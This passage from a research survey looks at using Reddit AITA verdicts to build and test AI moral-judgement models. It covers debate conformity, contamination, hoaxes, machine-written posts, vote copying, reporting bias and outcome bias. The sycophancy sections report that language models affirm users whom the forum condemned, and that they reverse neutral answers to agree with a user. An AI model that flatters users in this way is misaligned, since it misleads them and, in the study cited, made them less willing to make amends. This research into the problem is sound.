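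Procedure also matters when models discuss a case. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate the 1,000 most disputed of 3,272 recent AITA posts for up to four rounds. Before discussion, each pair of models agreed on 53 to 66 per cent of the posts. GPT-4.1 cleared the post's author in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with 51 to 56 per cent for the other two models.

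When both models in a debate answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1 per cent of debates, while the others changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. When the models took turns instead, GPT-4.1 conformed the most. Nearly 90 per cent of its debates with Claude ended in the first round if Claude spoke first, compared with about 40 per cent if GPT-4.1 did.

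A statistical model separated these two tendencies. In it, the log-odds of a verdict rise by α if the language model gave that verdict in the previous round, and by γ for each other language model that has already given it in the current round. For GPT-4.1, α was 2.12 and γ was 2.22, so its own earlier verdict multiplied the odds by about 8 and each matching verdict from another model multiplied them by about 9. For Claude, the figures were about 4 and 1. An agreed verdict from such a panel may therefore reflect the order in which the models answered, and a developer who used it as a reward would be training an agent partly on that order.

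### Forum verdicts as a test of flattery

AITA has also become a standard test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user too much. Researchers take a post that the forum condemned, present it to a model as the user's own, and check whether the model takes the user's side. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The top comment blamed the user, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Across 2,000 condemned posts, the eight models tested cleared the user 42 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 18 to 65 per cent.

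A later study by members of the same group, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. The eleven models it tested affirmed the user in 51 per cent of cases that the forum had condemned, compared with 0 per cent for people. The human figure is 0 because the researchers selected only posts whose winning verdict was YTA, though individual readers would have judged some of the posters not at fault. A model that leans towards NTA, the forum's most common verdict, would also fail this test, even if it did not flatter users.

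The same study gives better evidence that affirmation does harm. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot affirmed them rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right, and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends, than those whose chatbot did not. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers more highly. If developers train on such ratings, they will encourage affirmation, and Cheng and colleagues found that existing collections of rated answers already reward it.

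In a stricter test, researchers take a post whose author the forum judged not at fault, rewrite it from the other person's side, and check whether the model clears both narrators. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used 1,000 such pairs in a November 2026 update. They also measured three milder behaviours on 1,000 posts whose authors were judged at fault: reassuring the user, softening criticism, and accepting the user's account of the situation. They submitted every post through both the developer interface (API) and the ordinary chat website. The table combines all four measures.

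| Model | Programming interface | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more flattering on their websites than through the programming interface. Most earlier studies used the programming interface, so they may have underestimated how much flattery ordinary users see. DeepSeek was less flattering on its website, where it cleared both sides in 43.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 82.3 per cent through the programming interface. Klem and Peters suggest that hidden instructions on the websites may explain the differences, but their experiment could not test this.

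Siding with both people doesn't always require inconsistent judgements, although they also argue that it does. The models had to answer YTA or NTA, and someone who thinks that nobody behaved badly has to answer NTA twice. The forum's NTA verdict doesn't show that the other person was at fault, since some readers seem to use it when nobody is to blame. Some of these pairs are probably quarrels in which neither side did much wrong. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* audited an earlier version of the paired test and found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, sided with both people less often.

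The milder measures can count a reply as flattering because it is polite, even if it tells the user they were wrong. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human comments to be more open to the other person's view without changing their conclusions, and the comments' flattery scores went up.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes stories from *Scruples* and asks a model whether the author was wrong, first neutrally and then with the user's opinion added. In one story, the author leaves no tip when picking up food. In 14 of 15 neutral trials, the model answered that the author was not in the wrong, but it changed its answer in 4 of 5 trials where the user said the author was. This measures deference directly, since the model's answer is compared with its own neutral answer rather than the forum's verdict.

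### Posts the models may already have seen

Contamination means that test material, perhaps with its answers, was in a model's training data. This is a serious risk for AITA, because the verdicts appear directly below the stories. A model that has memorised a thread can repeat its verdict without judging the story, which would make the model's judgements look closer to the forum's than they are. In the flattery tests, contamination would probably hide some flattery, because a model that has memorised a YTA verdict is less likely to say the user was not at fault.

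The fragility and debate studies used posts from early 2025 for this reason, but that helps only until newer models train on those posts. Using recent posts also doesn't remove what a model has learned about the forum in general, such as its users' tendency to vote NTA or their usual response to stories about weddings.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* went further and kept only the 7 per cent of its rewritten posts that a language model no longer recognised. Those posts may be unusual. The models also judged the rewritten posts, whereas the commenters had judged the originals. In the fragility study, retelling a post without the forum's language changed about a fifth of verdicts, so some of the reported gap between models and people may come from the rewriting.

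Researchers still use older posts for convenience. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) combines 200 AITA posts from earlier collections with 400 posts gathered in March 2026 from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, a forum for opinions that the writers expect to be unpopular. New posts are hard to replace because developers cannot have trained a model on posts written after they collected its training data.

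### What harvesting still adds

Collecting more verdicts to train a judge model now seems hardly worthwhile for clear cases, such as stealing from a friend, because a current language model will usually give the majority's answer. Even Delphi needed few examples to do well.

Records of how people divided over a disputed dilemma are more useful, because a model's answers estimate the split poorly. The best correction so far drew on thousands of commenters' reasons. Dillion and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that any one language model can stand in for only a single participant, because it tends to reduce many people's judgements to the most common opinion.

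Harvesting also helps when a community differs from the average writer of English online. Gerard and Volkova's models, trained on a support group's own replies, matched that group better than a model given only a few examples. A general model may have been trained on the group's posts, but they are a tiny part of its training text, and developers later train it to give answers that a much wider public will like. Researchers still need a record of what members said to measure how far the model's answers have moved from the group's.

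## Noise in the collected judgements

A record of a community's judgements is useful only if it matches what its members think. Noise is any error that makes a recorded judgement differ from what the writer or the community meant. A program can misread a comment, the story being judged can be false or incomplete, voters can copy one another, and votes can be lost when a post disappears. Disagreement alone is not noise. If 60 per cent of a forum blames a story's author and 40 per cent does not, a record showing that split is accurate.

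### Misread comments

Quotations, and probably fiction, caused errors in the Hokkaido blog programs, which counted a slogan about war as a judgement against preventing a war. The AITA codes avoid most such mistakes, but not every comment has a usable code. In *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025), about half of the comments in AITA threads contained no judgement, and a small percentage were ambiguous. The researchers corrected misspelled codes and applied the label "unsure" to comments that contained several different codes. In the hand-checked sample for *Scruples*, 9 per cent of the comments marked as blaming the post's author expressed something else.

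These checks don't count irony separately, so its share of the errors is unknown. A reader who writes "NTA, who needs friends anyway" probably means the opposite, but a search for codes would count the comment in the author's favour.

Identifying who did what to whom takes more than searching for codes. *The Blame Game*, by Xi and Singh, studied how narrators describe the people in 32,696 AITA posts. A grammar program attaches "not" to the verb, so that "My mother did not give it to him" becomes "my mother, not give, it". Another program links "she" in a later sentence to the same mother, and a third labels who acts and who is acted upon. Xi and Singh hand-checked a simpler step, the search for the author's age and gender, on 300 posts. The search produced no false positives and missed 2 per cent of cases, but this gives little idea of how well the harder steps work.

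Misreading makes a community look more divided than it is. If a program reverses a fraction *e* of the verdicts on each side, a true share *p* becomes

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*.

If the misreading rate *e* is 5 per cent, a true share of 90 per cent appears as 86 per cent, and a true share of 60 per cent appears as 59 per cent. Researchers who have estimated *e* from a hand-checked sample can reverse the calculation, so misreading is easier to correct than most other noise.

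### Invented and one-sided stories

Some AITA stories are invented. MEL Magazine interviewed a hoaxer known as CartoonsHateHer, who wrote a popular post in the role of a bride who had sorted her wedding guests into the school houses from *Harry Potter*. Reagle (2025), in *Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?*, notes that CartoonsHateHer's 2020 book recounts 77 hoaxes on 16 Reddit forums. Another writer, Valentine, in *AITA for making over 40+ fake posts on reddit?*, lists 43 invented posts, most of them for AITA, and describes researching topics to make the stories believable. Moderators deleted many of these posts.

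These confessions show that hoaxes happen but give almost no evidence of how common they are. The two writers' 120 posts are few for a forum that received 1,689 submissions on one day in July 2022 (Reagle, 2023, *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*), but other hoaxers may never have confessed. Readers commenting on a MetaFilter post, chavenet's *Philosophy doesn't only matter for the ivory tower* (2024), guessed that between half and 90 per cent of AITA stories are fake. They based this only on their own impressions, and others replied that real people behave more strangely than sceptics assume.

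Editors don't reliably catch made-up stories either. *Help! I Couldn't Stop Writing Fake Dear Prudence Letters That Got Published* describes how its writer sent about 25 fake letters to the advice column Dear Prudence, which answered at least 12. Moderators can often judge a story only by how plausible it is. Reagle describes one story that a forum tagged "Suspected fake". A woman wrote that a hospital had switched her baby, and that within 51 days the family had repeated the genetic tests, hired a lawyer and an investigator, found their biological child, settled with the hospital and started an adoption.

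How much an invented story matters depends on what researchers want to learn from it. If they want verdicts, it may do little harm, since readers can sincerely judge a fictional conflict. Several MetaFilter commenters made this point by comparing AITA with the trolley problem, an invented dilemma about whether to divert a runaway tram. If researchers want evidence of consequences, an invented arrest doesn't show what follows from theft. Hoaxes can also distort the mix of cases. CartoonsHateHer says she chose *Harry Potter* because it divides Reddit's users, so a dataset with many hoaxes like hers could exaggerate how often everyday conflicts divide people.

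True stories can mislead too, because readers usually hear from only one of the people involved. Xi and Singh found that people who described themselves in less powerful words tended to receive less blame than those who used words suggesting dominance. This correlation may arise because careful wording can shift a verdict, or because people who behave badly have more dominant behaviour to describe. Later edits to a post can also mislead researchers unless they use the forum bot's copy.

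### Machine-written posts and comments

Estimates of how much text on Reddit is machine-written vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 51 forums from 2022 to 2024, including r/AITAH, a forum similar to AITA. Their detector tests whether the wording follows a language model's predictions unusually closely. They tested only texts of at least 250 tokens (words or parts of words), and counted a text as machine-written only if the detector gave at least a 99 per cent probability that it was.

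Among posts in r/AITAH's category of forums, the highest quarterly share flagged as machine-generated was 4.2 per cent, on a forum other than r/AITAH. Among comments, the share reached 8.5 per cent in one month on r/teenagers. Lowering the detector's threshold to 95 per cent doubled the overall estimate, so the figures from the stricter threshold are probably too low. But the detector also flagged some r/teenagers comments from before ChatGPT's release. La Cava and colleagues attribute these to primitive text generators, though the detector might also flag repetitive, unpunctuated text written by people.

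They also cite an earlier study that classified about 2.5 per cent of 982,000 Reddit posts as machine-written. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, puts the figure at around 5 per cent for Reddit as a whole. Stan Ventures reports that an AITA moderator believes AI may have written or edited up to half of all submissions there. This is a suspicion, but the moderator reads many of the submissions.

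"Written or edited" also covers different cases. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct their English may be telling the truth, while Valentine invented stories and used software to fix the grammar. Detecting machine-written text doesn't show which stories happened. The motives for automated posting are also uncertain. Datomancer (2025) suggests that some people do it to collect upvotes and sell the accounts, or to reuse the drama in videos, but admits that this is speculation.

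Machine-written comments are a more direct problem for harvesting, because the recorded verdict is a language model's. Such comments may be growing more slowly than many people fear. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined 223,775 comments from 149 communities and found that machine-written comments fell by 5.7 per cent in forums where people seek information, relative to the comparison forums. This result is a difference between types of forum, so it doesn't establish how many comments on AITA are machine-written.

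A small share of machine-written comments would have a limited effect on the totals. If people are evenly split over a story, and 5 per cent of the comments come from chatbots that clear the author 90 per cent of the time, the recorded share in the author's favour rises from 50 to 52 per cent. The effect could be larger in threads with few comments. La Cava and colleagues also excluded about three quarters of their collected comments through a length limit, so they could easily have missed short machine-written verdicts.

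### Why more votes don't always help

Even genuine, correctly read verdicts can give the wrong majority by chance. If 60 per cent of a community would blame an author and nine members vote independently, the probability that at most four of them blame the author is

Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 4,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from nine. The result is 0.267, so the vote returns the minority view about 27 per cent of the time. With 25 votes the risk falls to 15 per cent, and with 101 to 2 per cent.

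Now suppose that the author has left out a broken promise. Sixty per cent of readers would blame him if they knew about it, but only 35 per cent do after reading his version. A majority vote will clear him 83 per cent of the time with nine voters and more than 99 per cent of the time with 101. Every reader lacks the same fact, so adding votes only gives a more precise estimate of how readers react to the misleading story.

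In general, if a story shifts the average judgement by *b* and individual judgements vary around that average with variance σ², the expected squared error of the average of *N* independent votes is

*b*² + σ²/*N*.

Collecting more votes shrinks only the second term. Collecting more stories could help if some narrators made themselves look better and others made themselves look worse, but most people have an obvious reason to make themselves look better.

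### Copied votes

Copying also reduces the value of extra votes. If it creates a correlation ρ between any two readers' votes on a story, *N* votes contain about as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, a hundred votes are worth about nine, and no number of votes is worth more than ten.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) found some copying among Reddit voters by adding random votes to posts and comments. One random upvote raised the average final score of a post but had no significant effect on comments. One random downvote lowered the scores of both. The experiment measured popularity, so it doesn't show how often readers copy a moral verdict.

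*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* reports a preregistered experiment on moral verdicts with 2,159 adults. Each person read two of 135 AITA dilemmas, gave a verdict on each and rated their confidence. One group then saw what percentage of AITA commenters agreed and disagreed with them (controversy). Another saw how many commenters on each side sounded certain, a third saw both, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged each dilemma again.

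The researchers called a judgement weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident, and strengthened if the person kept their verdict and became more confident. They measured strengthening only for people who had not started at maximum confidence.

| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Controversy | 15.9% | 25.9% |
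| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The numbers shifted opinions even though nobody in the experiment saw an argument. Among people who saw only the controversy, 27.3 per cent of judgements weakened when the person was in the minority, compared with 7.9 per cent when they were in the majority. Each additional 10 percentage points of disagreement multiplied the odds of weakening by about 1.6.

How certain each side sounded also affected people's judgements. When people saw only this information, 18.5 per cent of judgements weakened if their own side sounded less certain than the other, compared with 5.3 per cent if it sounded at least as certain. When people saw both kinds of information, the difference remained for those in the majority (11.7 per cent compared with 4.0) but was not statistically significant for those in the minority (20.3 compared with 18.1).

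This is good evidence that visible opinion can pull judgements towards the majority, which would make a forum look more united than its members are. The size of the effect on AITA is uncertain. Many of the weakened judgements only dropped in confidence, which a verdict code would not record. Participants also committed to a judgement before seeing the percentages, whereas forum readers may see other people's verdicts before forming an opinion, so copying could be more common on a forum. Not every change is an error, since learning that others disagree can be a good reason to think again. The researchers could not determine whether the revised judgements were better.

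The percentages come from comments instead of upvotes, because vote totals tend to tilt heavily towards the majority or official verdict as users follow one another. Some votes are also fake. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's tools remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day, but that figure doesn't show how many remain.

Researchers can reduce copying by excluding comments written after the forum announces its verdict at 18 hours. This could discard a lot of data, since *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* found 4,695 threads with at least 50 comments after that point. Excluding those comments also would not remove any copying among the earlier ones.

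### Missing posts

Many verdicts disappear with their posts. Reagle checked the first thousand AITA submissions from March in three different years. Moderators had removed 14 per cent of those from 2018, 47 per cent from 2020 and 78 per cent from 2022. Authors had deleted 43 to 49 per cent in each year, and some posts were both removed and deleted. Most removals and deletions happened within the first day or week.

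Moderators probably remove some noise, since the rules forbid untruthful stories. Users may add noise when they delete their own posts. Reagle interviewed 30 Reddit users who had deleted posts on AITA and two other advice forums. Some had received unhelpful or aggressive comments, and others had solved their problem or feared that someone would find the post on their profile. If users who are judged to be in the wrong delete their posts more often, datasets will contain too few stories with that verdict, but the interviews can't show whether this happens.

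### Separating error from disagreement

The control group in the controversy experiment gives a rough measure of how often people are inconsistent. Its members judged the same dilemma twice with no new information, and 5.3 per cent of their judgements weakened. Even if every weakened judgement had been a changed verdict, that would be far below the 30 per cent or more who took the minority side on most of the study's dilemmas. Careless or random answers therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the division. However, the two judgements were only minutes apart, so people could have remembered their first answer.

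Readers may also disagree because they imagine different facts. For example, one assumes a friend knew about a plan, while another assumes she did not. They might agree if the author supplied that detail, so their disagreement is not evidence that they hold different values. The INFO code exists for such cases, but readers rarely use it.

### Remedies and their costs

Filtering removes whole posts or comments that seem unreliable. Xi and Singh kept only posts that had at least 50 top-level comments and where the majority of those comments matched the forum's official verdict. They also discarded posts with a verdict of ESH, NAH or INFO. This avoids some doubtful labels, but it excludes many posts with fewer comments and leaves out conflicts in which everybody or nobody was at fault.

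Filtering out machine-written text can also remove many human posts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are machine-written, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 45 machine-written posts and about 48 human ones. The human posts it removes may not be a random sample. Gilbert, who moderates r/AskHistorians, reports that people accused of using AI are often learners of English or people with disabilities. A stricter threshold for flagging posts keeps more human posts but lets more machine-written text through.

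An agreement threshold keeps a story only if nearly all its readers gave the same verdict. The table shows the effect of requiring at least eight of nine independent votes to agree.

| True share holding the majority view | Chance that most votes favour the minority view | Chance that the story passes the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Less than 0.1% | 93% |
| 80% | 2% | 44% |
| 70% | 10% | 20% |
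| 60% | 27% | 7% |

The rule keeps nearly all the easy cases and discards nearly all the hard ones. The few divided stories that pass also look nearly unanimous, and about one in twenty of the 60–40 stories that pass is labelled with the minority's verdict. The 95 per cent rule that Hendrycks and colleagues used for ETHICS is stricter, and would exclude at least 105 of the controversy study's 135 dilemmas. A model will usually score better on the remaining cases because they are easier. Agreement that comes from copying also passes the filter.

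Weighting reliable raters keeps every case but gives some people's votes more influence. If raters err independently and a rater is right with probability *a*, the best weight is log(*a*/(1 − *a*)). Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the less reliable raters to outvote one of the more reliable. This works well for tasks with a known answer, such as deciding whether a comment contains a verdict. For moral questions, researchers usually have to estimate reliability from agreement with other raters, so disagreement is counted as error and a person who consistently holds a minority view looks unreliable. Weighting people by how certain they sound has a similar problem, since a group can be confidently wrong.

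Keeping the full distribution of votes, as the Dirichlet-multinomial loss allows, preserves minority opinions but also the effects of misreading, copying and misleading stories. It also requires many votes per story, because a recorded share of 60 per cent has a standard error of 16 percentage points with nine independent votes and 5 points with a hundred. Only popular stories get that many votes, and some MetaFilter commenters suspect that these are the most likely to be fake.

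## Bias in what is written and how outcomes are judged

Collecting more judgements reduces random error but not bias, which is a systematic skew in what people write or how they judge it. For methods that learn from reported consequences, bias begins when people decide what is worth writing down.

### What people leave out

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) defines reporting bias as the gap between how often things happen and how often they appear in text. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appears 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times.

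Their figures for crashes show how large the gap can be. The last column divides the mentions by the number of crashes.

| Type of crash | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The text is not limited to American crashes in 2006, so only the comparison between rows means much. A plane crash got about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. Anyone who judged danger by the number of mentions would conclude that planes are riskier than motorcycles, although motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often per mile.

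Gordon and Van Durme say reporting bias arises because people avoid stating what their audience already knows or can work out, and because they prefer to talk about what is interesting. People rarely write "I paid for the book and then I owned it", and a blogger who reports a stabbing doesn't need to add that it hurt. The most certain consequences of an act may therefore be missing from text altogether.

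Reporting bias can also favour good news. "Won the race" is six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. In the Hokkaido group's blog corpus, too, positive sentences outnumbered negative ones. Researchers therefore can't correct for reporting bias by assuming that text is always too negative.

### How reporting changes the count

Suppose that an act turns out badly a fraction *b* of the time. Let *r*₁ be the chance that somebody writes about a bad outcome and *r*₂ the chance that somebody writes about a good one. If people perform the act *N* times, they produce *Nbr*₁ reports of bad outcomes and *N*(1 − *b*)*r*₂ reports of good ones. Dividing the bad reports by all the reports cancels *N* and gives

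P(bad | written) = *b* *r*₁ / (*b* *r*₁ + (1 − *b*) *r*₂).

Suppose an act goes wrong once in a thousand times (*b* = 0.001), and people report half of the bad outcomes (*r*₁ = 0.5) but only one in 2,000 of the good ones (*r*₂ = 0.0005). If people perform the act a million times, they will report 500 of the 1,000 bad outcomes and about 500 of the 999,000 good ones. About half of the reports will describe bad outcomes, so the Hokkaido program would rate this very safe act as ambiguous.

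The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because the odds of a bad outcome in text are the true odds multiplied by *r*₁/*r*₂, which is 1,000 in this example. A researcher who knew that ratio could divide the odds in text by it to recover the true odds. But hardly anyone records the outcomes that people don't write about, and the ratio differs from act to act. Suppose that deceiving a friend ends badly one time in five, and that people write about 2 per cent of the bad endings, which embarrass them, and 10 per cent of the funny ones. Only about 5 per cent of the reports then describe a bad ending. In the text, this act seems to go wrong about a tenth as often as the first one, although it actually goes wrong 200 times as often. Comparing each act with the corpus average would not help, because that corrects only a bias that all acts share.

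Language models learn from the same text but don't simply repeat its frequencies. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that models were better at estimating common things that people seldom mention, but overestimated very rare ones. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked larger models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. A more recent study of models trained on captioned images, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), found that they reason poorly about the kinds of information captions leave out. Changing the instructions given to caption writers looked more promising than increasing scale. Typical colours are an easy case because picture books and encyclopedias mention them, while few texts record how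 often ordinary acts pass without incident.

### Outcomes that the act did not cause

Even a complete record of what followed an act would not show what the act caused. Many people who go to hospital suffer pain afterwards, and some die, mostly because they were ill before they arrived. Illness is a confounder, a factor that affects both whether people do something and what happens to them.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 seriously ill people go to hospital, where 90 of them die. Of the 100 equally ill people who stay at home, 30 die. Another 9,000 people are healthy and stay at home, and 9 of them die. So 10 per cent of the people who go to hospital die, but only 0.4 per cent of those who stay at home do (39 of 9,100). Going to hospital looks 23 times as deadly as staying at home, although it cuts an ill person's risk of dying by two thirds.

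A fair comparison would set people who went to hospital against people who were equally ill but stayed at home, and a program that searches for "going to hospital" doesn't search for the second group. Counting only the words that come after the act doesn't help, because the deaths do happen after people go to hospital. Apologising and calling the police raise the same problem, since people mostly do these things after something has gone wrong.

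A program can avoid some of these errors by accepting only sentences that state a cause, which excludes many coincidences. "My uncle went to hospital and died a week later" gives only a sequence of events, while "he caught an infection because he went to hospital" states a cause. The Hokkaido group's searches for "because" forms had this advantage.

But "because" expresses only what the writer believes. Someone who writes that herbal tea cured her cold doesn't know how quickly she would have recovered without it. Relying on causal wording also doesn't correct for outcomes that nobody reported, and it may make the selection bias worse, since people have little reason to explain a result that everyone expects.

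Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for sentences that describe a failed expectation. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. By the same reasoning, "he drove home drunk but got back safely" is evidence that drunk driving is dangerous, although a program that counts outcomes would record a good one. Such sentences are useful evidence of what people expect, but people's expectations about risk can be wrong.

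### Judging a decision by how it ended

Knowing the outcome of a decision also biases explicit verdicts. In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), 20 students read about a physician who decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was the same in both versions.

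Bad results can be reasonable evidence of a bad decision if the physician knew something that the students did not. So Baron and Hershey also tested simple gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the choice to take the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

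In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The effect is therefore well supported, but people disagree about whether it is a mistake. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said outcomes shouldn't count, while most people in the newer study thought they should. The 44 people in that study who thought outcomes shouldn't count still gave higher ratings after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96).

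Both studies asked about the quality of a decision, whereas forum readers assign blame. Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish people more when the harm is worse, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and serious harm suggests carelessness. But an agent has to choose before it knows the outcome. If readers condemn someone for leaving a pan on the stove after it burns down a kitchen, but wouldn't have blamed them had there been no fire, a judge model trained on those verdicts learns to judge the act partly by luck.

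Posts tagged WIBTA partly avoid outcome bias because the people writing them haven't acted yet. Comparing verdicts on similar AITA and WIBTA stories might show how much outcomes influence readers, although people who ask in advance may also be more careful in other ways.

### Moral luck and the case for averages

Moral luck is the philosophical problem of whether the blame people deserve can depend on things they don't control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the term familiar in the 1970s. Suppose two drivers look at their phones for the same two seconds. One hits a child who has run into the road, and the other hits nobody. Many people blame the first driver more, although both took the same risk. Some philosophers think the drivers are equally blameworthy and the extra blame is an error. Others think people are responsible for what they actually do, and only one driver hit a child.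 Collecting more moral judgements can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree that people blame the first driver more.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can admit that any single outcome is partly luck and still defend counting outcomes. Over many thousands of journeys in which drivers look at their phones, the luck averages out, and the share that ends in a crash is good evidence of how dangerous the habit is. Baron and Hershey similarly point out that someone who knows nothing about a deck of cards can learn how many red cards it contains by drawing from it. This is probably the best argument for the Hokkaido method.

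The argument requires a fair draw, however, and reporting bias prevents that. Suppose that people write about half of the deaths from the bypass operation and 2 per cent of the successes. The true death rate is 8 per cent, but 68 per cent of the reports describe a death. Verdicts shift too. If readers react as they did in the 2023 study, their average rating over all operations is

0.92 × 1.78 + 0.08 × 0.68 = 1.69.

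It falls to 1.03 if we count only the operations that people write about. A hospital's full records would support the consequentialist's argument much better than any number of blogs would.

### The conflicts that forums cover

Forums also limit which kinds of act people judge. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, used a program to group 102,998 AITA posts by their vocabulary, then merged and named the groups by hand. The 47 topics they found cover 94 per cent of the posts. Communication and relationships are the most common, and most posts combine at least two topics, such as family and money. Some pairs of topics, such as restaurants and music, produce conflict even though neither topic sounds especially moral.

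*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at the kind of moral question each post raised. The study used 369,161 posts and about 11 million comments from 2018 to 2021. More than 1,200 people sorted 5,090 of the posts into 29 types, and a language model trained on their answers labelled the rest. A post could belong to several types. The last column of the table gives the average share of verdicts against the post's author, weighted by upvotes.

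| Type of dilemma | Share of posts | Verdicts against the author |
|---|---|---|
| Doing something that the other person disapproves of | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Not doing what the other person wants or expects | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Unintended harm | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Private feelings | 12.7% | 28.1% |
| Passing judgement on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |

Cheating (45.3 per cent) and deliberate dishonesty (43.2) drew more condemnation than intentional harm (39.2). A judge model trained on these verdicts might learn that lying is worse than hurting someone on purpose. Yudkin and colleagues caution against that conclusion, because the worst harms are probably missing from the forum. The post that best fits their category of intentional harm is about a deliberate insult.

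Some of these gaps come from the forum's rules. Nguyen and colleagues report that the rules prohibit posts about violence, revenge, reproductive autonomy and conflicts with large social groups. They also found no topic for the medical dilemmas common in television dramas, probably because few people face them in daily life. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* takes its dilemmas from their collection, so it has the same gaps.

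Neither list has a category for harm by institutions, such as a bank that misleads its customers or a factory that pollutes a river. Work comes up mostly as a conflict between individuals, as when an employer asks whether it was wrong to fire a man whose parents had died. The format encourages this, because one person describes their own behaviour and asks whether they are to blame. A harmful company policy may involve hundreds of employees, none of whom feels responsible enough to ask. If a developer used a judge model trained on AITA to guide a system that approves loans or allocates hospital beds, little of the model's training data would therefore be relevant.

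Yudkin and colleagues checked their results by asking a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe a dilemma of their own. Across the 29 types of dilemma, the correlation between the survey and AITA was 0.73 for frequency and 0.68 for ratings of wrongness. This is good evidence that AITA reflects the everyday conflicts Americans worry about. But the researchers asked for a personal experience that had made people worry about being in the wrong, so the survey leaves out institutional harm, as AITA does.

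### What gets attention

Nguyen and colleagues found that posts with a YTA verdict received 107.6 comments on average, compared with 79.4 for NTA. A researcher who keeps only posts with many comments will therefore further bias the sample towards authors who were judged to be in the wrong.

Outrage also seems to spread more easily against some targets than others. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral and emotional wording helped posts spread when the debate was about individuals, but that this effect weakened or reversed when the debate was about how institutions govern. This could make institutional harms even scarcer in datasets built from popular posts.

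On many platforms, a ranking program also decides what people see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to other groups, compared with a chronological feed. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), William Brady and colleagues ran a larger experiment, randomly giving 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network, one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The feed that ranked posts by engagement, meaning reactions such as likes and replies, made moral, emotional and group-related posts more visible. Its users overestimated the hostility between parties, although hardly anyone in the study interacted with such posts. Small groups of very active users produced most of the extreme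 posts and most of the reactions to them. A sample of the most visible posts would therefore exaggerate how angry a community is.

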